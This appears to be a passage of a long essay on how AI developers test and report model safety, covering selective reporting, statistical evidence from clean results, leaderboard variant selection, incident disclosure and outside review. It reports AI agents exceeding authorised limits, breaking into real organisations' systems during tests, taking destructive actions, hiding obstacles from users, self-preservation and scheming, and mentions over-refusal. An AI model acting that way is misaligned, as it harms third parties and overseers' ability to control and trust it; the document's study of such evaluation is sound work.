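Zvi makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, published in late 2026. Anthropic concluded that the model, like Opus 5.5, was below CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Zvi agrees, but wants to know how high a score would have changed that conclusion. In his view, Anthropic gathers a lot of data about each new model and then decides based on its general impression.

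Stein-Perlman's point therefore seems to apply to at least one late-2026 card, though not to every test in recent cards. Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview, for example, had a threshold for a notable result. A rule for combining such thresholds is harder to find. If a model crosses one and stays below four others, readers can't predict what Anthropic will conclude. Reed and colleagues noticed the same gap in Anthropic's 2025 report.

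Developers can reply that a fixed rule would be premature, because nobody yet knows how much weight each test deserves. Reed and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers publish, as a guide, a set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk. Developers could still depart from the guide, but would have to explain why.

The criticism matters less once a developer treats a model as dangerous. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber capability, so the main question for that risk is whether the model's safeguards work. Weak evidence can also justify caution. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing evaluations provide no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but argues that Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter precautions because the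 evaluations make the risk plausible. A developer that cites equally inconclusive tests as proof of safety has a weaker case.

### Comparing Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5

One result behind the CB-2 decision compares Mythos 5.2 with the earlier Opus 5.5. Participants used the models on demanding biological tasks and submitted reports. According to the passage Zvi quotes from the card, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without a model's help would take 15 working days for those made with Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 seems to have saved people nearly 80% more work than Opus 5.5, provided the other conditions were alike.

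| Condition | In the sentence that reports the comparison | Possible effect of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Apparently the same for both models | Graders might have understood "reproducing" differently |
| Model | Different | This is the difference under study |
| Participants | Not given | More expert teams might submit work that takes longer to reproduce |
| Tasks and time limit | Not given | A longer or harder task would probably lead to larger submissions |
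| Graders | Not given | One group might assume that people work more slowly |
| Other tools | Only "without" the model | Using another AI model would shorten the work |
| Type of average and number of submissions | Not given | A few extreme estimates could raise the average |
| Uncertainty | Not given | Chance might explain part or all of the gap |

A single sentence can't include all of these conditions, so readers have to look for the missing ones elsewhere in the card. Whether the average is a mean or a median could alone make a large difference. If graders estimated eight days for nine submissions and 78 days for a tenth, the mean would be 15 days, but the median would be eight, about the same as the figure for Opus 5.5.

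Teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. If the Opus 5.5 teams had better or worse software, the comparison would partly measure that difference. Anthropic could have checked the graders by mixing some of the Opus 5.5 submissions, unlabelled, with the new ones.

In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. These answers are weak evidence of how much the model helped, because people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as METR's first experiment showed.

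Even a fair comparison of working days wouldn't establish how dangerous the model is, because a plan can take weeks to reproduce and still be unworkable. No submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports Anthropic's conclusion more directly than the number of days does.

It can also be unclear which model a result describes. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed one of its autonomy thresholds, which concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Zvi disputes this, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. But that estimate is for a different internal model. METR had also tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Zvi thinks the models are similar enough for his objection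 to stand.

### Tests built from known failures

Developers also use fixed tests to track progress from one model to the next. When OpenAI finds a new kind of model failure, it often builds a test for it and runs it on later models. Its GPT-6.2 system cards cover failures such as bypassing explicit restrictions, hiding obstacles from users, taking destructive actions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents.

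Testing a new model on requests that an old model failed is a sensible way to check whether an old problem has returned, but it can make the new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests and their failures are unrelated. If a developer collects 50 requests on which the old model failed and gives them to the new one, the new model will fail on about five. The developer could report that failures fell from 50 to five, although each model would fail on about five of 50 fresh requests. Readers therefore need to know whether the developer selected the test items because the old model had failed on them. OpenAI may well write new tasks after identifying a problem, which would avoid much of this bias.

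A flawed test can still help show which models are more reliable. Hsu and Arnesen's test understated how often OpenAI's models respect warnings in real use, but OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

### Anthropic's advice

In its November 2026 post, Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists and subject experts design evaluations together. The specialists can decide how to sample and score answers, while the experts identify realistic risks and define a good response. Anthropic warns that the question format and the arrangement of answer options can affect results, as experiments on both have shown.

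Anthropic also warns against relying on refusal rates. According to Ryan, its example is a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it wouldn't give a person in crisis the support or referral to human help they needed. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. It also wants more tests with long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

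Anthropic asks developers to begin with three steps: define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report statistical uncertainty. These steps make each test more reliable but don't ensure that two tests are comparable, because a developer could follow all three and still test an old and a new model with different harnesses. Anthropic also recommends documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results, and this would do more to reveal such a confound.

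Anthropic's guidance on evaluations of users' wellbeing says that testers' method of access to a model and the test environment should match the claim being made. It also suggests splitting a broad quality into dimensions and scoring each as pass or fail. Those scores would show readers whether a new model improved in every dimension or got better in one and worse in another.

### Reasons for withholding detail

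Developers have legitimate reasons for omitting some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the risk that malicious actors could use it and the commercial sensitivity of details about computing power and training. Published test questions may also end up in later models' training data. Those models could then score well from memory, which would confound comparisons with older models that were not trained on the questions.

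These reasons apply to some details much more than others. A prompt that draws out a dangerous ability in testing might also work for an attacker. But an attacker gains little from learning that a developer used different judges for two models, or gave one of them eight attempts and the other a single attempt.

When an example question is sensitive, Reed and colleagues suggest redacting its most dangerous part, such as the name of a pathogen. Publishing one example would also reveal much less to future models than publishing the whole test. If even a redacted account is too risky, STREAM recommends giving the details to an independent organisation and including that organisation's statement in the report. Anthropic has begun giving METR access similar to an employee's, partly so that an outsider can examine information Anthropic won't publish.

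Some omissions may simply result from time pressure, since developers work to tight commercial schedules and several teams may contribute tests to one report. The STREAM checklist includes how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, which would help readers judge how carefully the developer considered them. Reuel's interviews suggest that concern for reputation also contributes to omissions. Readers usually can't tell why a developer omitted something unless it states what it left out and why.

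## Selective reporting and unpublished internal testing

A developer can fully describe every test in a system card and still mislead readers through its choice of which tests to include. Developers run more tests than they publish, and leaving some out does little harm if the choice doesn't depend on the results. Selective reporting means choosing which tests, conditions or analyses to publish in a way that does depend on the results. If a developer reports more selectively on its new model than it did on the old one, the selection confounds comparisons between them, and readers usually can't detect it from the card.

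### Four filters

Results can drop out at four points between a developer's tests and its published card.

| Filter | What readers see | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests not published | Nine tests that the model passed | A tenth that it failed |
| Conditions dropped | The failure rate in short conversations | The failure rate in long ones |
| Analyses chosen after the results | The rate under one definition of harm | The rate under another definition the team tried |
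| Models never released | A card for the version that passed | Results for the versions that failed |

An unpublished test isn't necessarily a sign of selective reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was coming, but none had appeared by 9 April. Google later published a report, which is one of the three that Reed and colleagues graded. The delay kept early users from seeing the results, but it doesn't show that Google withheld them because they were bad.

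Dropping a condition can reverse a comparison, as it would in the earlier example of two models that ranked differently with and without safeguards.

The missing condition may also be how a company runs the model internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argued at a September 2026 briefing that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they have used their models. A company may run a model internally with its safeguards off and before much safety testing. Chan based this on that summer's incidents and didn't link it to a specific one.

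Choosing the analysis after seeing the results can mislead even if the team applies the same rule to both models. In another invented test, each model gives 1,000 answers. The old model gives 60 clearly harmful answers and 20 borderline ones, and the new model gives 40 clearly harmful answers and 50 borderline ones. The failure rate falls from 6% to 4% if only clearly harmful answers count, but rises from 8% to 9% if borderline ones count too. Either definition may be reasonable, but a team that calculates both rates and publishes only the comparison that favours its new model has chosen the definition based on the result.

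The last filter exists because developers normally publish a card when they release a model. A version that the company abandons for poor results usually gets no card, so published cards mostly describe models that did well enough to be released.

Developers need not publish every internal test. During training, engineers repeatedly run automated checks on unfinished versions of a model, often to see whether a change worked or the software is broken, and outsiders would not expect to see those results. A test matters to readers if it bears on a claim in the card, for example because it used the released model or because managers relied on it when deciding to release. For such a test, readers can ask whether the developer would have published the opposite result.

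Selective reporting may bias published results even when everyone acts in good faith. A team is right to discard a test with a faulty scoring program, but people look harder for faults in results they dislike. If some tests are seriously faulty and the team checks only the tests its model fails, it will discard some unfavorable results but keep every favorable result from a faulty test.

### What a clean result is worth

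Selection matters a great deal for clean results, in which testers saw no failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change a reader's mind.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the worse one, it gives a harmful answer to a share *p*₁ of prompts, and under the better one, to a smaller share *p*₀. If the prompts are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*₁)^*n* under the worse hypothesis and (1 − *p*₀)^*n* under the better one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

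[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

If the ratio is 1, a clean result is equally likely under either hypothesis, so it is not evidence for either. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly a clean result favours the better hypothesis.

In Kaur's main example, a developer runs 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public set AdvBench, and the two possible harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. The worse model would produce a clean result 59.4% of the time and the better one 77.1% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. After a clean result, a reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to about 44%.

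The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the reader's probability for the worse hypothesis falls from 50% to about 7%. If the better rate is half the worse one, a developer who wants a ratio of 0.1 needs 458 prompts when the worse rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

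Kaur disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. In a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the failure rate under the worse hypothesis is above about 0.13%. If the two hypothesised rates are 1% and 0.5%, a single failure favours the better hypothesis, because a model with the 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. For rarer harms, a single failure is more informative than a clean result. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it raises the probability of the worse hypothesis from 50% to about 61%, a larger shift than a clean result produces in the other direction.

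These calculations treat every prompt as independent evidence, but many test sets contain groups of similar prompts. If the prompts come in groups of ten and the results within each group are only slightly correlated (a correlation of 0.1), 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from what users and attackers send. Finding no failures on one kind of prompt puts no limit on the failure rate for another kind unless there is reason to think the two are related.

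A skilled red team can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's full campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then about 0.11 times as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). Kaur warns that a campaign of 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, counts as one trial, not 100. To know the 90% figure, testers would have to try the same method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that hardly any developers report such a check.

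### Publishing one clean result out of five

Kaur's formula applies to a test the developer would have reported whatever the outcome. To see the effect of selection, suppose a developer writes a test with 100 prompts and the possible harm rates are 1% and 0.5%. The worse model has a 36.6% chance of a clean result and the better one has a 60.6% chance, a ratio of about 0.60.

Now suppose the developer writes five independent versions of the test, runs them all on the same model and publishes a clean result if there is one. The worse model has a 63.4% chance of failing at least once on each version. The chance that it fails on all five is 0.634^5, or 10.2%, so the developer has an 89.8% chance of getting a clean result to publish. For the better model, that chance is 99.0%. The ratio of the two chances is 0.898/0.990, or about 0.91.

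| Tests run and results | Chance with a 1% harm rate | Chance with a 0.5% harm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, clean | 36.6% | 60.6% | 0.60 |
| Five versions, at least one clean | 89.8% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| Five versions, exactly one clean | 29.6% | 7.3% | 4.0 |
| Five versions, all clean | 0.7% | 8.2% | 0.08 |

In all four rows, the developer can truthfully report on the card that there were no failures in 100 prompts. A reader who assumes this was the only test will lower the probability of the worse hypothesis from 50% to 38%. If the reader knew that the developer had run five versions of the test and selected one with no failures, the probability would fall only to 48%. If the reader also knew that each of the other four versions had produced a failure, it would rise to 80%.

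The unpublished results can therefore make the model look better or worse than the published result does. If all five versions were clean, the developer has undersold its model by publishing only one. If none was clean and the developer publishes nothing, the likelihood ratio is about 11 in favour of the worse hypothesis, but only for someone who knows that the developer ran five tests and would have published a clean result.

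Two companies could publish identical results from identical prompts, one after running a single test and the other after running five. The number of unreported tests then confounds the comparison, even though the published protocols look the same.

The example assumes the five versions are independent. Real versions would probably share some prompts or wording. If they overlapped so much that either all five were clean or none was, choosing among them would make no difference and the ratio would stay at 0.60. Most real cases probably lie between 0.60 and 0.91.

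A team can produce the same bias without meaning to hide anything. It may find a failure, decide that the prompt was unfair, rewrite the test, and repeat this until the model passes. If the developer instead retrains the model after each failure, the earlier results no longer describe the current model, so the developer may fairly report only the last test, provided that test used new prompts. If it reused the old prompts, the model may have learned to handle only those.

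### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents private testing with selective publication on Chatbot Arena, a capability ranking. Members of the public send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site's operators calculate each model's score from the votes. The paper analysed data from about two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some developers had tested several unreleased variants on the site and published only the score of the variant they chose to release. Meta had tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

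The scores measure which answers people prefer, not safety, and the study doesn't show that developers treat safety tests the same way. But it does show how selection can raise a score. If 27 variants are equally good and each one's score has a 95% margin of error of 20 points, the highest score will, on average, be about 20 points too high by chance. On the usual scale for such scores, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of contests.

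Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its competitors' models did.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. By its count, it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear.

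LMArena estimates that choosing among 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. It dismisses a figure of more than 100 points, saying it came from a simulation whose spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. New votes do correct for luck, because they did not affect which variant was chosen. Adding 3,000 votes cast after the choice to 3,000 cast before it roughly halves the error.

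LMArena also rejected the claim that identical copies of a model could receive substantially different scores, pointing out that the scores in the researchers' example, 1,069 and 1,054, had overlapping margins of error. The overlap is a good reason not to call one copy better than the other, but a developer can still exploit random differences of this size by submitting several variants and keeping the highest score.

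In an earlier reply, the operators said that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases, so a developer can't simply pick its highest test score to report. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, objected that if the developer releases whichever variant scored highest, the published score is still the highest one. Willison added that the public could have used the withdrawn scores to judge how well each company is doing at building useful models.

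LMArena has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. If the variants really differ in quality, testing helps a developer find the best one, which benefits users, and the published score becomes a fair estimate for that model once enough new votes have come in. But the score is still a poor guide to the developer's typical work, and a rival that submitted one variant had only one chance to find a good one.

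Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every submitted variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to, say, three private variants at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. A developer that tested ten variants would avoid the mark, but with the margin of error above, the best of ten equal variants would still score about 16 points too high. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena lists only generally available models, so variants that are never released do not appear on the leaderboard (LMArena, 2025). Singh and colleagues kept their central claim about undisclosed private testing in the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

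### A model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The trade publication ITPro also attributes this explanation to OpenAI in a headline accompanying its article *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

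A company that withholds a model after finding a problem is using its tests as it should, and the public learned of OpenAI's decision and the reason for it. But the reported reason doesn't include a failure rate or a number of tasks, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether its successor does better. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the published comparisons described earlier measure it against GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved model.

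If readers see only the models that pass, the published failure rates can be too low even when every test is accurate. Suppose a developer has ten candidate models, each of which exceeds its authority in 4% of tasks. The developer tests each model on 100 tasks and releases those with at most two violations. Each model has about a 23% chance of passing, so the developer will typically release two or three. The violation rates in their model cards will average about 1.6%, less than half the true rate.

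In practice, candidate models differ in safety, and a release test also removes some that really are less safe. The released models will then be safer on average than the rejected ones, though not as safe as their scores suggest. The developer can correct the scores by retesting each model on new tasks after deciding to release it, and publishing the second result whatever it is.

### Incidents during testing

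Companies also learn about their models from accidents during testing, and these accidents may never appear as a score in any card. A developer could truthfully report that a model stayed within its limits on all 100 prompts of one test, even if the same model had broken out of its test environment during another.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Gioino reports that, according to Anthropic, they ran without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on its public versions. Readers could therefore have learned little about the conditions of the break-ins from the safeguards described in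 a published card.

Three to four months passed between the earliest of these evaluations and the disclosure. That delay alone isn't evidence of concealment, because Anthropic may not have noticed the break-ins when they happened, and a company that does notice one has reason to investigate and warn the victims before telling the public. Judging the delay also requires knowing when the company found out.

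Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal review of its models' behaviour had found its agents interacting in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when an incident's significance is unclear.

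California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outsiders have found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not separately confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

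OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack on Hugging Face. In the statements that AP and NPR quote, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes the number.

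Even if the count of 80 incidents is accurate, it can't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than a competitor's. Eighty incidents would be a rate of 0.8% in 10,000 test runs, but 0.0008% in ten million. "Losing control" might mean anything from opening a forbidden web page to attacking another company. The count also depends on how thoroughly the company searched. If one developer reviews all its records and finds 80 incidents, and another reviews a tenth of its records and finds ten, the second has probably had more. A comparison of OpenAI's 80 incidents with the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure would therefore be confounded by at least the number of runs, the definition of an incident and the thoroughness of the search.

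The state also makes an allegation that bears more directly on concealment. It claims that OpenAI refused to give state investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, that delay came from poor monitoring, which is a serious failing but different from hiding a known incident.

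### Reasons for secrecy

Developers can give several good reasons for not publishing a test, but each reason has to justify withholding the specific thing withheld, whether that is the questions, the score or the fact that the test took place. Even a sound reason biases the published record if it applies mainly to bad results, though it does little to bias the record if it would have applied equally to good ones.

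Of the reasons for secrecy, the need to keep test questions out of later models' training data justifies the least, because developers can publish scores without revealing the questions. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, which would let several developers report results on the same questions without seeing them.

Developers have good reason not to write a full report on every minor test, because checking the results, explaining the method and getting approval from lawyers all take time. But Kaur points out that reporting the basic figures, such as the number of prompts and failures, requires no new data. Lack of time should also affect good and bad results about equally, so it is an unconvincing explanation when a developer writes up nine tests its model passed but not the one it failed.

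The strongest reason to keep test results secret is that they may contain dangerous information, but that risk varies with the result. A test in which a model gives useful help with a weapon is riskier to describe than one in which it fails. Suppose a model averages 20% on seven such tests and 70% on three others. If the developer withholds those three for safety, readers will see an average of 20% when the true average is 35%. Even if each decision to withhold is right, the published results will make the model look safer than the full results would.

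The developer can reduce this error by stating how many tests it withheld and whether they would make the model look more dangerous. In the rare case where even that would help an attacker, it can tell a government instead. Google and other companies made a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Under the pledge, they can withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets only if the harm from publishing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society, and they should still share the details with their home governments, according to Nolan and Kahn.

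One commercial concern is that a list of tests on unreleased models may show competitors what a company is building and when it plans to launch. Delaying publication can address this, since the information loses most of its value to competitors once the model is released or abandoned. Singh and colleagues also accept that developers have valid reasons to test unreleased models anonymously, as long as the scores are published.

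The other concern is that a bad result will drive away customers or bring lawsuits. This is a poor reason for leaving a result out of a safety comparison, because it applies only to bad results. The fear is understandable, though. When reporting is voluntary, a company that searches its records and reports 80 incidents may attract more hostile attention than one that never looked. Rules that required every developer to search and report in the same way would remove much of that disadvantage.

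### Pre-registration and test logs

Medicine faced a similar problem when early drug trials treated the absence of observed harm as proof of safety. In Kaur's account, disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, led to the modern requirement that researchers register their plans in advance and run trials large enough to detect a problem. Before AI developers decide whether to release a model, Kaur wants them to pre-register the categories of harm they will test, the lowest harm rate they need to detect, how they will choose the prompts, and what results would change their decision.

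For a comparison of two models, the plan would also have to name the exact versions, the judge, the number of attempts and the rule for borderline answers. In the example with 1,000 answers from each model, a team that had registered the narrow definition of harm could report the fall from 6% to 4% as its main result. It could still report the rise from 8% to 9% under the broader definition, as long as it labelled this as a later analysis. Pre-registration allows unplanned analyses, some of which turn out to be valuable, but it lets readers see which analysis the team chose before it knew the results.

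A developer can register a plan without revealing it. It can deposit the plan with an outside organisation, or publish a hash of it, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Nobody could work out the test questions from the hash, but changing a single word of the plan would produce a different hash, so when the developer later shows the plan to an auditor, the auditor can check that it is the original.

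Even with registration, a developer can register five tests and mention only the one with a clean result. Preventing this requires a log of all tests run. To be useful, the log would need to include every test on a release candidate and every test that managers used in a release decision, even if the team stopped the test early. Each entry could list a number, the date, a code name for the model, the type of harm, the number of prompts, and whether the developer published the result, withheld it or abandoned the test, and why.

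Even a log without results would help. In the example of five test versions, a reader who sees only the published card will use a likelihood ratio of 0.60. A reader who learns from the log that the developer ran five versions, and assumes that the developer chose the published one because it was clean, will use 0.91. If the log also records whether each version was clean, the reader can tell the case with a ratio of 0.08 from the case with a ratio of 4.0. The developer can provide all of this without publishing any prompts or answers.

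Any counts in the log should use the same unit throughout. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience.

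An incident log would instead need to record when the incident happened, when the company discovered it, when it told the people affected, and how many test runs it had searched. The dates would let readers distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure, and the number of runs would let them convert a count, such as California's 80, into a rate.

Developers could keep an unwelcome test out of a log by labelling it routine development, so they would have to define which tests count before running them. The test software could create each entry automatically when a run starts, before anyone knows the result. Someone outside the company would still have to compare the log with the company's computing records from time to time. The assessors to whom OpenAI began giving internal access in November 2026 might be suited to this job.

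## Peer review and outside assessment

Developers publish their own system cards, usually on their own websites, without needing approval from an editor or outside expert. Some cards include results from outside testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers such as METR and Apollo had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. OpenAI said it reports their findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

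### What reviewers see

In peer review, a scientific journal or conference asks a few independent experts to assess a paper before accepting it. Reviewers judge whether the design can answer the question and whether the results support the argument. They can request a missing control condition, or ask why one jailbreak had more attempts than another. But they work from what the researchers submitted. They seldom rerun the tests, and they usually cannot find out about tests that the researchers left out.

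Some errors can't be detected from a paper alone. Gringras's March results included 2,000 answers from the wrong Gemini model, and a reader would have had no reason to suspect it.

Reviewers also accept papers with problems they could have seen. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted Huang's paper, which compared a jailbreak given 392 attempts per request with one given a single attempt. NeurIPS accepted a criticism of that comparison by Chouldechova and colleagues about two years later.

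Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. The organisers estimated that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the process. Passing peer review should make readers somewhat more confident in a safety comparison, but they still need to check the number of attempts and the judge.

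### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *Nature* published a paper about the model that September, after eight experts reviewed it. According to the journal, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

The reviewers wanted to know more about R1's training data and safety. If the training data had included benchmark questions, R1 could have answered them from memory. DeepSeek explained how it had tried to remove such questions, and added results from benchmarks that R1 could not have memorised because they were released after it.

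DeepSeek also toned down passages that described the model in human terms, and added a section comparing its safety with that of competitors' models. DeepSeek rated R1 without its filter as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and R1 with the filter as much safer. Many system cards of the time did not give results both with and without safeguards. The comparison is limited because DeepSeek ran the tests itself and the GPT-4o version was 16 months old when the paper appeared.

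Reviewers also asked whether R1 had learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not, although its web data may have contained text those models had generated. The reviewers could judge whether this answer was plausible but could not search the training data. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, found the answer credible partly because other laboratories had since got strong results with similar methods. Those laboratories' results were better evidence than DeepSeek's assurance, and they were possible because DeepSeek had published its method.

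### Objections to peer review

*Nature* took about five months to review the R1 paper and another two to publish it. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and was reporting results for a successor by November, so a review that slow would often describe a model that customers no longer use.

A developer can release a model before review is finished by publishing the model's card on release day, sending the evidence to reviewers and correcting the card later. It can also have the protocol reviewed before it runs the tests. Some journals do this with registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. A reviewer who notices a missing condition at that stage can still get it added. One review can cover several releases if the developer keeps the same protocol.

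Confidentiality is a harder problem. The people best qualified to review a frontier model often work for competitors, and a prompt that gets a model to help with a weapon should not be sent to several anonymous reviewers. Reviewers can ask whether both models received the same prompt without seeing it. Judging whether the prompt was a good one does require seeing it, and should be left to assessors who work under contract and on secure premises.

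### Four kinds of outside check

Outside assessors do several different jobs, and each job can expose different problems in a comparison.

| Check | What the assessor does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting the model | Runs its own tests or repeats the developer's | Scores that depend on the developer's judge or harness | Failures in versions it can't test |
| Reviewing the evidence | Examines the developer's methods, data and reasoning | Unequal elicitation, or a conclusion that doesn't follow | Evidence the developer didn't supply |
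| Working inside the company | Searches internal records and tests unreleased models | Withheld results and problems during training | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Auditing compliance | Compares what the company does with a law, a standard or its own policy | Broken promises | Faults in the law, standard or policy |

Auditors could find that a developer followed its testing policy exactly, even if the policy calls for eight attempts on the old model and one on the new. Retesting both models with the same number of attempts would expose the unfair comparison, but would not show whether the developer had followed its policy.

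Retesting depends on what the developer provides. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final version, a "railfree" version, the models' raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says so at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether the approval changed anything.

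In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days with a model instead of weeks, often through a single connection with usage limits that they share with other testers. A new model can therefore look safer than an old one just because testers had less time with it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said.

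### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation, support for dangerous actions and attempts to get around safety checks. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI tested how Claude models handled conflicting instructions and jailbreaks, and whether they invented facts or schemed. The models did well with conflicting instructions and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

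OpenAI's report, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, says that the companies did not aim for exact comparisons, because each had different access to the other's models and knew its own much better. OpenAI tested the Claude models through the public interface, usually with reasoning on. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, so the results don't describe the finished products. Anthropic also did not test GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model, so the findings were already partly out of date.

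When a company compares its own model with a competitor's, familiarity with its own model can distort the result in either direction. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests when tested by someone who doesn't know them well, but each company knows its own model well enough to make it fail on 14%. Each company would report that its own model is worse. A company that had tuned its model against the same tests would find that its own model is better.

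If both companies ran the same tests on both models, they could average the results. In the example each model would score 12%, and the false gap would disappear, just as counterbalancing removes a simple order effect. The averages would still mislead if one company knew its own model better than the other did. In 2025 each company chose its own tests, so they couldn't make even this correction.

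### Gray Swan's public tracker

An outside assessor can give every company's models the same test. The startup Gray Swan does this in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 indicators. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Gray Swan says it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions.

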